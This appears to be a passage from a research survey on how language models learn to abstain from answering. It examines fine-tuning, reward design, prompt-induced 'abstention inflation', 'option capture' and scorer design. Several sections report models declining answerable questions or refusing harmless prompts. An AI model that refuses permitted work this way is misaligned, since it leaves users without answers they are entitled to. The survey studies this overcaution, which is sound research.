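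Low entropy, like uniform wording, doesn't by itself show that the judgement is poor. The rationales in the training data also begin in many different ways, so some of the gap reflects that variety.

Kim and Kim also ran a related test that is more informative about the judgement. They blanked out each word of a question in turn and recorded the word whose removal changed the entropy most. On 79 of the harmless questions, people judged this word relevant to the question's meaning in 78 cases for the rationale-only Llama, but in only 7 for the version trained with statements. In that version's other 72 cases, the word was either alarming (48) or irrelevant (24).

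#### How uniform refusals are in released models

Released models have differed greatly in how much stock wording they use. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* compared their replies to 200 harmful requests, so its figures also concern safety refusals. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, compared with 77% for Llama 3.1 8B, 68% for Llama 3.1 70B and 9% for GPT-5.3. The three older models often used something close to a template.

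Apologies occurred in more than 90% of refusals by the OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but in 0% to 4% by early 2026. A phrase list that relied on "sorry" would therefore record a steep fall in refusals between those models even if they had declined the same requests. The lack of hedging did not change, as the study found none in the refusals of any of its 16 model versions.

Applying these safety results to epistemic abstention is an inference. The training process is the same and can attach a fixed opening to a cue in either case. But the evidence of harm is usually in the request itself, whereas the text of an obscure question doesn't show whether a particular model knows the answer. Abstention training could therefore make a model rely even more on surface cues. The rationale-only remedy is also harder to apply to abstention, because "I don't know who won" has no obvious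 explanation specific to the question. When a question has a false premise, the model can explain what is wrong with the premise.

### Abstention that depends on an instruction

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied epistemic abstention using reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and training makes those with higher rewards more probable. For short questions, a correct answer received 1 point, a refusal such as "I don't know" 0.1, a wrong answer 0 and a reply in the wrong format −0.2. If a question has a known answer, a guess therefore has a higher expected reward than a refusal when its chance of being right is above 10%. Unlike training a model to copy a target sentence, this reward links abstention to the model's chance of being right.

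The models learned to refuse early in training, when the rate of wrong answers fell sharply but accuracy barely rose. Accuracy improved substantially only later. By the end, one version of Qwen3-4B answered 28.9% of the TriviaQA test questions incorrectly, down from 65.9%, and 45.4% correctly, up from 33.7%. This model had learned more than a refusal phrase, because indiscriminate abstention would also have reduced its correct answers.

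Yet the behaviour could depend completely on the prompt. In a separate experiment, only half of the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When Wang and colleagues removed this instruction from all the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend that developers put such an instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation.

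One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model sometimes produces. If the model never wrote "I don't know" without an instruction, training had no such reply to reward on the half of the prompts that lacked one. The instruction may have allowed the model to express uncertainty it had already detected, so the result doesn't show that it abstained at random when the instruction was present. But a test with the instruction can't predict how the model will behave without it. Wang and colleagues don't break the result down by model or type of question, so it is unclear how widely it applies.

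An instruction can also produce abstention without any judgement. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested systems that answer questions about a building from a robot's camera views. Some questions had no clear answer, such as what is on the white cabinet when the room has several white cabinets. A detailed prompt about abstaining raised one system's abstention rate on such questions from 27.2% to 99.5%. But the system's precision and accuracy imply that it also abstained on every answerable question. Its discrimination was therefore slightly below zero, which makes it a real example of Model C with an abstention rate close to 100%.

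### Question wording in place of evidence

Fine-tuning seemed to work much better in the same study. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and text, on answerable and unanswerable questions. Its abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 26.9% to 83.3%. The test had equal numbers of both kinds of question, so discrimination can be calculated from the published accuracy. Discrimination rose from 19 to 73 points.

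The images contributed almost nothing to this improvement. When Wu and colleagues randomised them, discrimination was still 72 points. A version of the model fine-tuned on text alone reached 73. A simple classifier that used only word frequencies in the question reached 72, and BERT, a small language model from 2018, reached 70.

The classifiers show that the wording of the questions alone was enough for a high score, but a model could have reached the same score another way. The randomised images show that this model did not need the visual evidence. Words such as "who" and "design" were much more common in one kind of question than in the other, probably because annotators had written the unanswerable questions to fit five set categories. The fine-tuned models also gave the same reply to the same question in different scenes, even when only one scene contained the answer.

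Model B behaves this way, and a high discrimination score did not reveal it. SelfAware has a similar weakness, as Wagner's classifier showed. In the robot study the missing information was visual, so the experiment doesn't show how often models rely on wording instead of stored knowledge.

### What the targets teach about unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning that isn't aimed at abstention also teaches a model what to do when it lacks a fact. If a target response includes facts that the base model doesn't know, training rewards the model for confidently stating details it doesn't know. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tried to remove such facts from the targets.

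The main method, Recall Rewrite, divides each target response into separate claims. A second model writes five questions about each factual claim, and the base model answers each question twice. The method keeps a claim if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The second model then rewrites the response without the unknown claims, and can turn it into a refusal if too little remains.

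Becker and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B by asking it for biographies of 500 people. After standard fine-tuning, it refused 4 times. After Recall Rewrite, it refused 252 times, and the share of factually supported claims in the remaining biographies rose from 36% to 56%. Almost all the refusals were about people or things that the standard model had made up facts about. This is good evidence that the refusals depended on what the model knew, although on a second test it also refused some questions about well-known subjects. A major drawback was that the total number of supported claims in the biographies fell by about half.

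Removing unfamiliar claims was probably not enough to teach refusal. Another method in the comparison deleted claims to which the base model assigned a low probability, and its model refused only 3 biographies. The two methods identify unfamiliar claims differently, which could also have affected the result. Still, the result fits the idea that training must include examples of how to respond when the model lacks the information.

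Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared changing the weight of training examples with changing their target responses. They selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning data using influence functions, which estimate how a small change in an example's weight would affect a chosen behaviour. Doubling the weight of these examples or deleting them had no reliable effect on abstention in four models. Replacing their responses with varied abstentions consistently increased abstention.

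The choice of examples also mattered. The gains were largest on questions with unknown answers and questions with false premises, the two kinds the researchers had used to select the examples. When they rewrote the responses to randomly chosen examples instead, the overall effect was weaker but more even across other kinds of question. We would expect this if training on abstentions for arbitrary questions mainly raised the general tendency to abstain. Both conditions used varied wording, so that can't explain the difference between them.

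### When abstention carries over to new domains

If training had taught only a phrase tied to familiar topics, abstention should get worse on new topics. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training on half the subjects in a dataset and testing on the other half. They measured average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. The table compares their method's results on the new subjects with those of ordinary fine-tuning.

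| Model | ParaRel, their method | ParaRel, ordinary | MMLU, their method | MMLU, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 69.4 | 68.4 | 24.8 | 26.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 74.6 | 78.1 | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 77.3 | 64.1 | 77.4 | 67.4 |

Zhang and colleagues' method did better in four of the six comparisons, with large gains only for the biggest model. When they trained on five datasets together, the method also did better on HaluEval, which was not in the training data. They conclude that refusal is a "meta-skill" that transfers between tasks.

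The results support some transfer, but we can't tell from average precision how much of it comes from better judgement. A model that ranked its answers at random would have an average precision close to its accuracy, so a model can improve its score just by answering more questions correctly. The confidence measure also combines the probability of "sure" with the probability of the answer, so part of the gain could come from the answer probabilities rather than the trained statement.

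The comparison between subjects makes topic cues a less likely explanation. The text encoder that Seo and colleagues used to predict a model's errors on ParaRel lost most of its predictive power when the subjects changed. A model that had learned only to express uncertainty on certain subjects should also do much worse on new ones, and the 13B model did not obviously do so. Cues common to many subjects, such as an unusual name or a request for an exact date, could still carry over.

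In tests by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of the requests in FActScore, which asks for long factual answers, after training, and the other model refused about 20%. They attribute this to caution that the models learned on short questions and carried over to long answers. However, training also included long answers, and the reward for these required support for every factual claim. Their test counts a refusal with no claims as correct. If the reward did too, training would have encouraged long-form refusals directly.

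Transfer can also fail between questions that seem closely related. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* found that refusals carried over poorly from one type of hallucination to another. A test on new subjects would not have revealed this if all its questions had been of the first type.

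## When the answer format produces the abstention

Wang and colleagues found that correct abstention could disappear when they removed an instruction from the prompt. A prompt can also make a model decline questions it would otherwise answer. Ling and colleagues call this Abstention Inflation and ran ten experiments on it.

Three commercial models answered 1,000 true/false logic questions with and without "Unknown" as a third option. Each question lists some facts and a conclusion, and the model has to say whether the conclusion is true or false. Half the questions came from FLD, a computer-generated set of formal deductions, and half from FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary language. With "Unknown" available, the models abstained on 34.5% of questions on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Adding "Unknown" to four-option exam questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2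 points, and no model abstained on more than 7.4% of any exam set.

Ling and colleagues accessed the models through a partner company that hosts them on its own hardware. They say this made the models perform very differently from the public versions, so the exact rates may not apply to public models with the same names.

The style of the labels doesn't explain why the two kinds of question gave such different results. When Ling and colleagues relabelled the true/false options as A, B and C, abstention changed by at most 6.3 points. But two other differences complicate the comparison. Both prompts gained an option, but the true/false instruction now also asked whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined". The questions also differ in content, since the facts in a logic puzzle may leave the conclusion open, whereas an exam question normally has its answer among the options.

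They then replaced "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know", which made no significant difference. The unrelated words "Triangular" and "Cerulean" produced abstention rates within 6.2 points of those for "Unknown". One reply described the choice of "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty". "Cerulean" had a significantly weaker effect than "Unknown" in two of the six combinations of model and dataset, but the difference was small.

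This shows that a model can use almost any word as an abstention label. It doesn't show that any extra option would cause abstention, because the instruction still mentioned "undetermined" (or "uncertain" for FOLIO), and "Cerulean" was the only label left that could express that.

### How many answers the models knew

Ling and colleagues took the questions on which the models had abstained and told the models to choose True or False. The models got about 66% right, and Ling and colleagues concluded that the abstentions came from bias, not inability.

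However, guessing alone would get 50% right. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share k of these questions and guesses the rest. Then:

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66, so k = 0.32

On this reading, the models could have answered about a third of the declined questions without guessing. Abstaining is reasonable on the other two thirds, where they would have had to guess. Ling and colleagues make the same calculation in an appendix and get results from about 5% to 67%, depending on the model and dataset.

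They call the 32% a strict lower bound on the share of unwarranted abstentions, but it could be too high. In the rerun, they continued the earlier conversation, told the model to pay more attention and said that the question "can be reasoned out based on objective factors". This gave the model a second attempt and a strong hint that the facts settled the matter. The calculation also assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses with a 50% chance of being right. A model with a 66% chance of being right on every question would get the same score without being sure of any answer. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention none, that model should abstain whenever a wrong answer loses more than about 1.9 points, but the prompts didn't state a penalty.

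The main experiment allows a rough check without the hint. The table applies the same assumption to the models' original accuracy. Under that assumption, a model that gets 78.4% of the questions right must be guessing on about 43% of them.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Implied share guessed | Abstention with "Unknown" | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 43% | 42.4% | 25.4 |
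| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 76% | 69.4% | 38.7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 47% | 38.6% | 22.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 26% | 19.4% | 11.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 32% | 22.2% | 12.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 24% | 15.4% | 8.8 |

In every row, the model abstained on fewer questions than it had apparently been guessing on. If the new option left its other answers unchanged, the lost accuracy comes entirely from declined questions it had previously got right. On average, these make up 19.8/34.5, or about 57%, of the declined questions, which would put k at only about 15%.

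The table suggests that GPT-5.4-nano was genuinely uncertain when it abstained on FLD. Ling and colleagues describe this result as the clearest single case against genuine uncertainty, because the model abstained on more questions than it had answered correctly. But a model that guesses on three quarters of the questions has good reason to abstain on 69% of them. In the rerun, GPT-5.4-nano correctly answered 52.5% of the FLD questions it had declined, which is not significantly better than chance.

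These calculations are rough, since models can also be confidently wrong. But they show that a large rise in abstention is not by itself evidence of bias, and that some of the rise was probably warranted.

### Why the models said they abstained

In another experiment, Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had chosen "Unknown". The options were that the question had been too difficult for the model or that the information given was insufficient for any answer. The models chose insufficient information in 94.6% to 100% of cases. Ling and colleagues see this as a failure of introspection, because the models could often answer when required to.

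But in these datasets "Unknown" means that the facts neither prove nor disprove the conclusion, so the second explanation mostly restates the answer. A model that fails to find a proof may easily conclude that none exists. One FLD question asks whether the facts show that "Kendra is presidential". Without the "Unknown" option, GPT-5.4-nano chained five facts and correctly answered True. With the option, it wrote that no fact directly stated one of the intermediate steps and answered "Unknown". This is a mistake about the facts, which is different from a false report of ignorance.

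### Whether the model had already worked out the answer

Ling and colleagues argue that a model often works out the right answer and then overrides it at the last stage. They tested this with a classifier that judged whether the model's written reasoning supported the conclusion, contradicted it or left it open. The classifier failed to recover the correct answer from 34.4% of the reasoning texts when "Unknown" was not an option and from 37.0% when it was. Adding the option therefore seemed to change the reasoning much less than it changed the final answers.

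The result is much weaker for the questions on which the models abstained. For these, 40.6% of the reasoning texts pointed to the right answer and 37.4% to the wrong one, a difference that is not statistically significant. Ling and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the rerun for their claim that the models could have answered.

They also examined the layers of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, using the logit lens. This method applies the model's final output step to its state at each layer to show which token would be most probable at that point. Adding the "Unknown" option made that answer more probable relative to the other two, mostly in the last 8 of 33 layers. At the final layer, the increase in log-probability was 11.7 for the version with supervised fine-tuning, 5.4 for the base model and 0.6 for a version trained with reinforcement learning alone.

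This is evidence that supervised fine-tuning strengthens the response to an "Unknown" option. It is weaker evidence of an override, because we would expect a label to become more probable when the prompt lists it as a permitted answer. Ling and colleagues also note that they didn't look for the correct True or False answer in the middle layers, so its presence there is an inference.

### Evidence that the questions still mattered

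The remaining experiments rule out purely random abstention. Ling and colleagues took the questions that the models had abstained on and repeated each one three times. The models abstained all three times on 66.1% of them, compared with about 8.2% expected from independent random choices at their overall abstention rates. Changing the temperature shifted the abstention rate by at most 7.4 points, and changing the position of "Unknown" shifted it by at most 4.1 points. Either a fixed bias or real uncertainty about particular questions could explain this stability.

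Abstention also rose with the number of steps in the proof (a correlation of 0.32), as we would expect if the models recognised harder questions. But difficulty doesn't fully explain abstention, because the rate could exceed 20% even on proofs of one to three steps. In the Gemma 4 family, instruction tuning raised both accuracy and abstention in the two smaller models. On FLD, each point of accuracy gained came with about 0.8 to 1.5 points of extra abstention. In the two larger models, the gap in abstention between the base and tuned versions largely closed.

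The best evidence for genuine judgement comes from 600 further questions whose conclusions the facts left open. The models chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of these and 34.5% of the answerable ones, a difference of about 51 percentage points.

Ling and colleagues accept that the models could tell the two groups apart, but they argue that the signal is still unreliable because adding the same option produced 34.5% abstention on true/false questions and at most 7.4% on four-option ones. This is a good argument against comparing abstention rates across formats, but it doesn't show that the models ignored their uncertainty within a format. The difference between formats could also partly reflect the different questions and instructions.

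### Options and instructions in other tests

An explicit option can also help a model abstain when it should. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) put the answer options for five reading questions into one shared list and deleted two of the correct answers. The prompt allowed the model to answer "none". In a second version, each question had its own short list that included "none of these" as an option.

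Qwen3-32B declined 0.7% of the questions without a correct answer in the first version and 47.8% in the second. It also wrongly declined 10.9% of the answerable questions there, up from zero. The published rates imply that all eleven models distinguished the two kinds of question better with the printed option. Some of the gain may come from the shorter lists, but these models could notice a missing answer more often than the first version showed.

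In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found that adding an abstention option to medical questions generally increased measured uncertainty more than removing key facts did. They measured uncertainty by how many options a model had to keep to include the right answer 90% of the time. An extra option can increase that number simply by being available.

People also judged some of the questions with missing facts and found abstention appropriate for 77.55% of them. The model abstained on only 13.16% of the questions where abstention was appropriate, and 71.43% of its abstentions were appropriate. Random abstention would have been appropriate about 78% of the time, so this check gives no evidence that the model chose the right questions to abstain on. The percentages match a sample of 49 questions with only seven abstentions, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

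Models don't always abstain when given the option. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct answer from mathematics questions and told models that they would lose points for a wrong choice but none for "ABSTAIN". They focused on questions that each model had previously answered correctly every time. Gemini-3.0-Flash still chose a wrong option on 31.2% of them, falling to 9.1% when the prompt explicitly told it to abstain if no listed option was valid. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 points changed the rate by no more than 1.5 percentage points in any of six models. A model certain that every option was wrong should abstain at any of these penalties, so the failures suggest that the models often didn't treat the missing answer as a reason to abstain.

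Stronger instructions can raise abstention without making a model better at telling answerable from unanswerable questions. In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) kept the same "I Don't Know/None of the Above" option and varied how strongly the prompt urged caution. On questions about Carnatic music, GPT-4 Turbo declined 32.8% of the unanswerable questions with no warning, 50.8% with a warning and 62.2% with an extreme warning. It also declined more of the answerable questions, rising from about 8% to 17% and then 31%. The gap between the two rates grew from about 25 to 34 points with the first warning, but did not grow further with the extreme one.

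Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, found similar effects in models that use a search tool. They removed the relevant articles from the search index and made the tool report that it had found nothing. On one set of questions, with only the tool's message changed, Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained 25.3% of the time when the message was just the token "NULL_RESULT", 34.2% when it included an explanation, and 69.6% when it also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown".

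Claude Opus 5.5 mostly ignored the tool's messages and answered from memory. A system prompt telling it to answer "unknown" when it lacked supporting evidence raised its abstention on the same questions from 0.4% to 21.4%. Its correct answers from memory fell from 41.6% to 22.2%, while its wrong answers fell only from 52.9% to 50.6%. The new abstentions mostly replaced correct answers, although the model was following an instruction about evidence rather than malfunctioning.

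### Option capture

Training can make a model use an abstention option out of habit. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) studied distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Distilled models can stop declining questions they declined before, and Rath tried to fix this by adding refusal examples to the training data.

The examples came from BBQ, a test of social bias in which every question has an "unknown" option. Half of the questions include enough information to choose between two people, and the rest don't, so "unknown" is the correct answer to those. In Rath's first examples, which made up 1% to 7% of the training data, the answer was always the letter of the "unknown" option.

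At every dose, SmolLM2-1.7B chose "unknown" on at least 98% of the questions that the text left open, compared with 28% after the same training without refusal examples. But it also abstained on nearly all of a set of questions that the text did settle, naming a person on at most 3.2% of them.

Rath then tested the models on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions with four options. Without an abstention option, the models got 68% to 77% right, close to the original model's 76%. When Rath added "Cannot be determined", the models chose it on 63% to 95% of the questions. The original model chose it on 14%, and a control model fine-tuned without refusal examples chose it on 3%. Rath calls this "option capture", a habit of choosing an abstention option whenever the prompt offers one, even where abstention is never correct.

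The option is "never correct" because every question has an answer, whether or not the model knows it. The loss of accuracy when the option is available helps show whether the model could have answered the questions it declined. After the 7% dose, accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 75% to 4% with the option available, so the model was declining many questions it could answer. The smaller SmolLM2-360M, with no extra training, chose the option on 93% of the harder ARC-Challenge questions, but its accuracy fell by only 23 points. It would have answered about a quarter of the declined questions correctly, which is what guessing among four options gives.

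Before running a wider test, Rath decided to count a model as showing capture if it chose the option at least 5 points more often than its original version did on at least two of three benchmarks. The table shows how often versions of SmolLM2-1.7B chose the option.

| Training | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.1% | 13.0% | 0.8% | No |
| Control, no refusal examples | 6.0% | 8.6% | 0.0% | No |
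| Paired examples, 0.1% | 16.0% | 18.6% | 0.0% | Yes |
| Paired examples, 0.5% | 38.7% | 33.4% | 0.0% | Yes |
| Paired examples in mixed formats, 5% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 0.1% | No |
| Preference training | 86.5% | 67.8% | 34.1% | Yes |

Adding 52 paired examples to 51,760 ordinary ones was enough to meet the criterion, even though pairing each open question with a matching one that the text answered might seem a good way to teach a model when to abstain. Such small numbers of paired examples didn't cause the near-total abstention on BBQ that larger numbers did, but they still lowered accuracy on the questions that had answers.

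The model avoided capture when the examples mixed formats, with some answered by letter, some answered in free text and some with shuffled options. This suggests that the uniform letter format helped create the habit. However, the model still failed to preserve its earlier refusals, which was the original problem. Two other methods, which trained the model to stay close to its own earlier answers, also avoided capture but didn't reliably preserve its refusals.

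Even without refusal examples, ordinary fine-tuning raised Phi-3.5-mini's use of the abstention option on ARC-Challenge from 3.5% to 20.1%, and that model also met the criterion. Rath studied models with at most 3.8 billion parameters and trained most of the repaired versions only once, so the exact doses may not apply to larger models.

### Why banning words leaves the trigger in place

A model that abstains by choosing a label doesn't need a refusal phrase. The models in Ling and colleagues' experiment could abstain by writing "Cerulean", and Rath's by choosing a letter. A ban on "I don't know" or "cannot be determined" would affect neither. A tester could ban the label itself, but the model would have to choose one of the remaining answers. The test would then measure what the model answers when it can't abstain, rather than whether its abstention depends on particular words.

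The same problem can affect open-ended replies. If a prompt encourages abstention, a model with one phrase blocked may use another, and its abstention rate may hardly change. This would show that the abstentions didn't depend on the blocked phrase, but the prompt could still be causing them. To check, a tester needs to ask the same questions with and without the offer to abstain, keeping the rest of the instruction the same. A further version should add an option unrelated to uncertainty. "Cerulean" would have served this purpose if the instruction had not still mentioned "undetermined".

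## Building paraphrase sets that separate wording from decision

Ling and colleagues reworded a single abstention label. Testers can do the same with whole replies by building a paraphrase set, a collection of differently worded abstentions meant to carry the same meaning. One set could include "I don't know that", "I have no record of that" and "That isn't something I know". Testers can use the set to vary the abstentions in a model's training data, or to check whether a scorer recognises unfamiliar wording. They can also paraphrase questions in the same way.

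### What each kind of rewording can test

| What the tester rewords | What stays the same | Explanation under test |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions in the training data | The questions, and which of them call for abstention | The model has memorised one phrase |
| Replies given to a scorer | The decision to abstain | The scorer counts only familiar wording |
| Questions put to the model | The fact needed to answer | The model reacts to a surface cue in the question |

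Rewording the replies tests only the scorer. A tester might write 20 abstentions in reply to the Rosenblatt question and check that the scorer labels them all as abstentions. The test also needs answers that contain abstention words, such as "I don't know for certain, but I believe it was Michio Sugeno". Otherwise, a scorer that labelled everything as an abstention would pass.

Consistent abstention across rewordings of a question is weak evidence of recognised uncertainty, because rewording can remove only the cues that the question doesn't need. Rewording is meant to expose Model B, which reacts to the form of a question, but Model B would decline both "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" and "Name the 2010 winner of the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award", because both mention an award and a year. If a model declines one and answers the other, its decision depended on the phrasing.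 Consistency does count against purely random abstention. If Model C decided at random each time, it would make the same decision on all five versions of a question only about 9% of the time.

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, applied this method to safety refusals. They took 2,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and generated five rewordings of each. The models accepted some wordings and refused close paraphrases of them. But the researchers identified refusals by cue words such as "can't" and "sorry". If a model refused two versions of a prompt but used a cue word in only one reply, it would have seemed to change its decision.

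A tester who suspects that the prompt's format is affecting the results has to reword the instructions and options. *Dr. No* (2026) used reworded option labels to check an intervention on a model's internal features.

### Collecting and writing the sentences

The set should start with abstentions from several models, because sentences from a single model family, like the references Yin and colleagues used, may miss phrasings that other models use. The prompts for collecting abstentions shouldn't contain a sentence the models can copy.

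The next step is to group the sentences by grammatical frame, the pattern left after replacing specific words with blanks. "I don't know that" and "I don't know this" share a frame, and so do "I'm not sure" and "I'm not certain". Shaib, Elazar and colleagues automated a similar grouping in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024). Their program labels each word with its part of speech and searches for sequences of four to eight labels that recur across many texts. It would match "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" with "a humorous insight into the perceived class", although they have only the word "a" in common. It would also match "I'm not sure" with "I'm not hungry", so people still need to check the groups.

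Sampling more randomly from a model does not reliably produce new frames. When Shaib and colleagues had OLMo-7B summarise film reviews, between 95.8% and 97.8% of the summaries contained a common six-word pattern, whichever sampling settings they used. People therefore need to write some of the sentences, with openings and structures that the collected replies lack.

Automatic filters can let through rewrites that are too similar to the original. Anonto and colleagues required each new prompt to have an embedding similarity of at least 0.60 to the original and a character overlap of at most 0.90. "I don't know that" and "I don't know this" use ten different letters between them and share eight, an overlap of 0.80, so the second would pass the overlap limit as a rewrite of the first.

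### Checking that the meaning is the same

The 25 templates in *Distinguishable Deletion* show why people need to check the meaning of each sentence. The paper presents them all as ways of saying "I don't know", but they differ in what they tell the user:

- "I'm not sure" leaves open that the model has a good guess.
- "I'm unable to provide an answer to that" gives no reason and could be a safety refusal.
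- "That's outside my area of expertise" describes a limit on the model's role.
- "That's something I need to look up" suggests that an answer may follow later.

It is better to show reviewers each sentence after a question and ask whether it gives an answer, what reason it gives for not answering, how certain it sounds and whether it objects to the question. Asking only whether two sentences "mean the same" could miss these differences. A sentence belongs in the set only if reviewers independently judge it the same as the others on all four points.

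A language model is a weaker check on whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) used one small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, both to write paraphrases and to judge them. The judge was tested on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Only 64% of the pairs it accepted had a human rating of at least 4 out of 5. Keeping only its most confident decisions raised this to 92%, but the judge then found only 6.5% of the equivalent pairs. It would probably do better on sentences written as paraphrases, because only about a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent.

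### Keeping whole frames out of training

Once the set is ready, the tester divides it into training and test sentences. A random division fails, and six sentences are enough to show why.

| Frame | With "that" | With "this" |
|---|---|---|
| I don't know ... | I don't know that. | I don't know this. |
| I have no record of ... | I have no record of that. | I have no record of this. |
| ... isn't something I know | That isn't something I know. | This isn't something I know. |

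Suppose a tester trains a scorer on four of these sentences and tests it on the other two. Of the 15 possible test pairs, only 3 keep a whole frame out of training. In the other 12, both test sentences have a near-copy in the training set. Near-copies such as "I don't know that" and "I don't know this" are not independent tests, so after most random splits the scorer could pass without recognising any new wording.

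This problem also occurs in other kinds of text. *Sanitizing Synthetic Training Data Generation for Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (2020) describes a random split that put questions from the same template in both training and test sets, and replaces it with one that holds out whole templates. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) found that allowing the same item text in both sets overstated the scores of word-based classifiers that sort purchases into categories by 0.8 to 8.6 points. Keeping identical items in the same set still left near-duplicates across the two sets.

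Grouping examples by the wrong feature can leave the leak in place. *KinyaMed* (2026) split its dataset by "family", and no family or exact text appeared in both the training and test sets. Yet all 114,321 test examples reused a phrase from the training set, and that phrase determined the label. Even with a good grouping, a random shuffle may move old examples between the training and test sets when the dataset grows. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) avoids this by assigning each group according to a fixed code computed from the group's name.

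Examples in a judge's prompt also count as familiar wording. Kirichenko and colleagues list "I don't know", "I am not sure" and "I can't say" in their judge prompt for AbstentionBench, so a test of how that judge handles unfamiliar wording should avoid all three.

#### Different frames, same opening

Training can favor two phrases for the same reason even if their structures differ. "I don't know that" and "I have no record of that" both begin with "I", so training that makes "I" a more probable first token can make both sentences more likely.

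*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a paper on safety refusals, shows how closely a first token can be tied to a decision. When Llama-3.1-8B was given open-ended questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity whose answers could help someone cause harm, the large majority of its refusals began with "I". Almost none of its other replies did, and those most often began with "The" or "To".

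A stricter split therefore holds out every frame with a particular opening. In the example, the tester would train on the four sentences that begin with "I" and test on "That isn't something I know" and "This isn't something I know".

The same split can help test a model trained to abstain. The tester can measure the probability the model gives to a held-out sentence after questions it can answer and after questions it can't. If training taught only the practised sentences, it should do little to widen the gap between these probabilities. A wider gap would show that the effect extends beyond those sentences, although a surface cue in the questions could also cause it.

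### Measuring variety

Three simple measures describe how varied a collection of abstentions is. The share of the most common phrase is the proportion of replies that contain it. Entropy over frames is −Σ p ln p, the formula used earlier for first-token entropy, where p is the share of replies that use each frame. Raising e to the power of this entropy gives the number of equally common frames that would produce the same entropy, which is easier to interpret. The distinct n-gram ratio is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams.

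Suppose a model abstains ten times. It writes "I don't know that" five times, "I don't know this" twice, "I have no record of that" twice and "That isn't something I know" once.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of replies containing "I don't know" | 70% |
| Entropy over frames | 0.80, equivalent to 2.2 equally common frames |
| Entropy over opening words | 0.33, equivalent to 1.4 equally common openings |
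| Distinct two-word sequences | 13 of 35, or 0.37 |

The model used four different sentences, but its openings were nearly all the same. The 25 templates in *Distinguishable Deletion* have a similar weakness. All are different sentences, but 16 begin with "I" or "I'm" and 7 with "That" or "That's". If a model used each template equally often, its openings would be only as varied as about 2.5 equally common ones.

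The distinct n-gram ratio tends to fall as a sample grows because common sequences recur, so testers should compare samples of similar size. Shaib and colleagues also measure repetition by compressing the sequence of part-of-speech labels with a standard file compressor. The labels compress more when a text repeats grammatical patterns, even if the words vary.

### How varied wording can hide a habit

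Suppose Model C always says "I don't know", and a phrase detector searches for "don't know". The detector reports a 60% abstention rate on both answerable and unanswerable questions, which makes the problem obvious.

Suppose a developer retrains Model C to use the 25 templates equally often, without changing when it abstains. Only two of the templates contain "don't know", so the detector measures an abstention rate of 4.8% on both kinds of question. The developer could easily conclude that the training had almost stopped the model from declining questions it can answer, when it still declines 60% of them.

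If the selective model in the earlier table used the same 25 templates, the detector would also understate its discrimination, reporting 4 points instead of 50. A scorer that recognised all the templates would report the true rates for both models.

The scorer has to recognise varied refusal wording, and even then the variation may not correct the model's decision about whether to answer, as Kim and Kim found with their 15 phrasings of safety refusals.

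### Guard models and refusal style

Pinneri and Louizos tested whether guard models rate a reply's safety consistently when its wording changes but its meaning does not. This is a different task from detecting abstention, but some of the replies were safety refusals. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, below the 0.5 threshold, so it labelled the second refusal unsafe. The two sentences are not perfect paraphrases, because only the second implies that the conversation is unsafe.

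The researchers also used refusals written by people, in styles ranging from formal to joking. Llama Guard 3 8B gave every refusal an average score above 0.95 across the prompts. On at least one prompt, though, its score for "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" differed from its score for the reference refusal by 0.96. Its score for an informal refusal beginning with "Oof" never differed from the reference score by more than about 0.02. A high average can therefore make a model look insensitive to style even when it makes large errors on particular prompts, and a refusal's informality doesn't reliably predict those errors.

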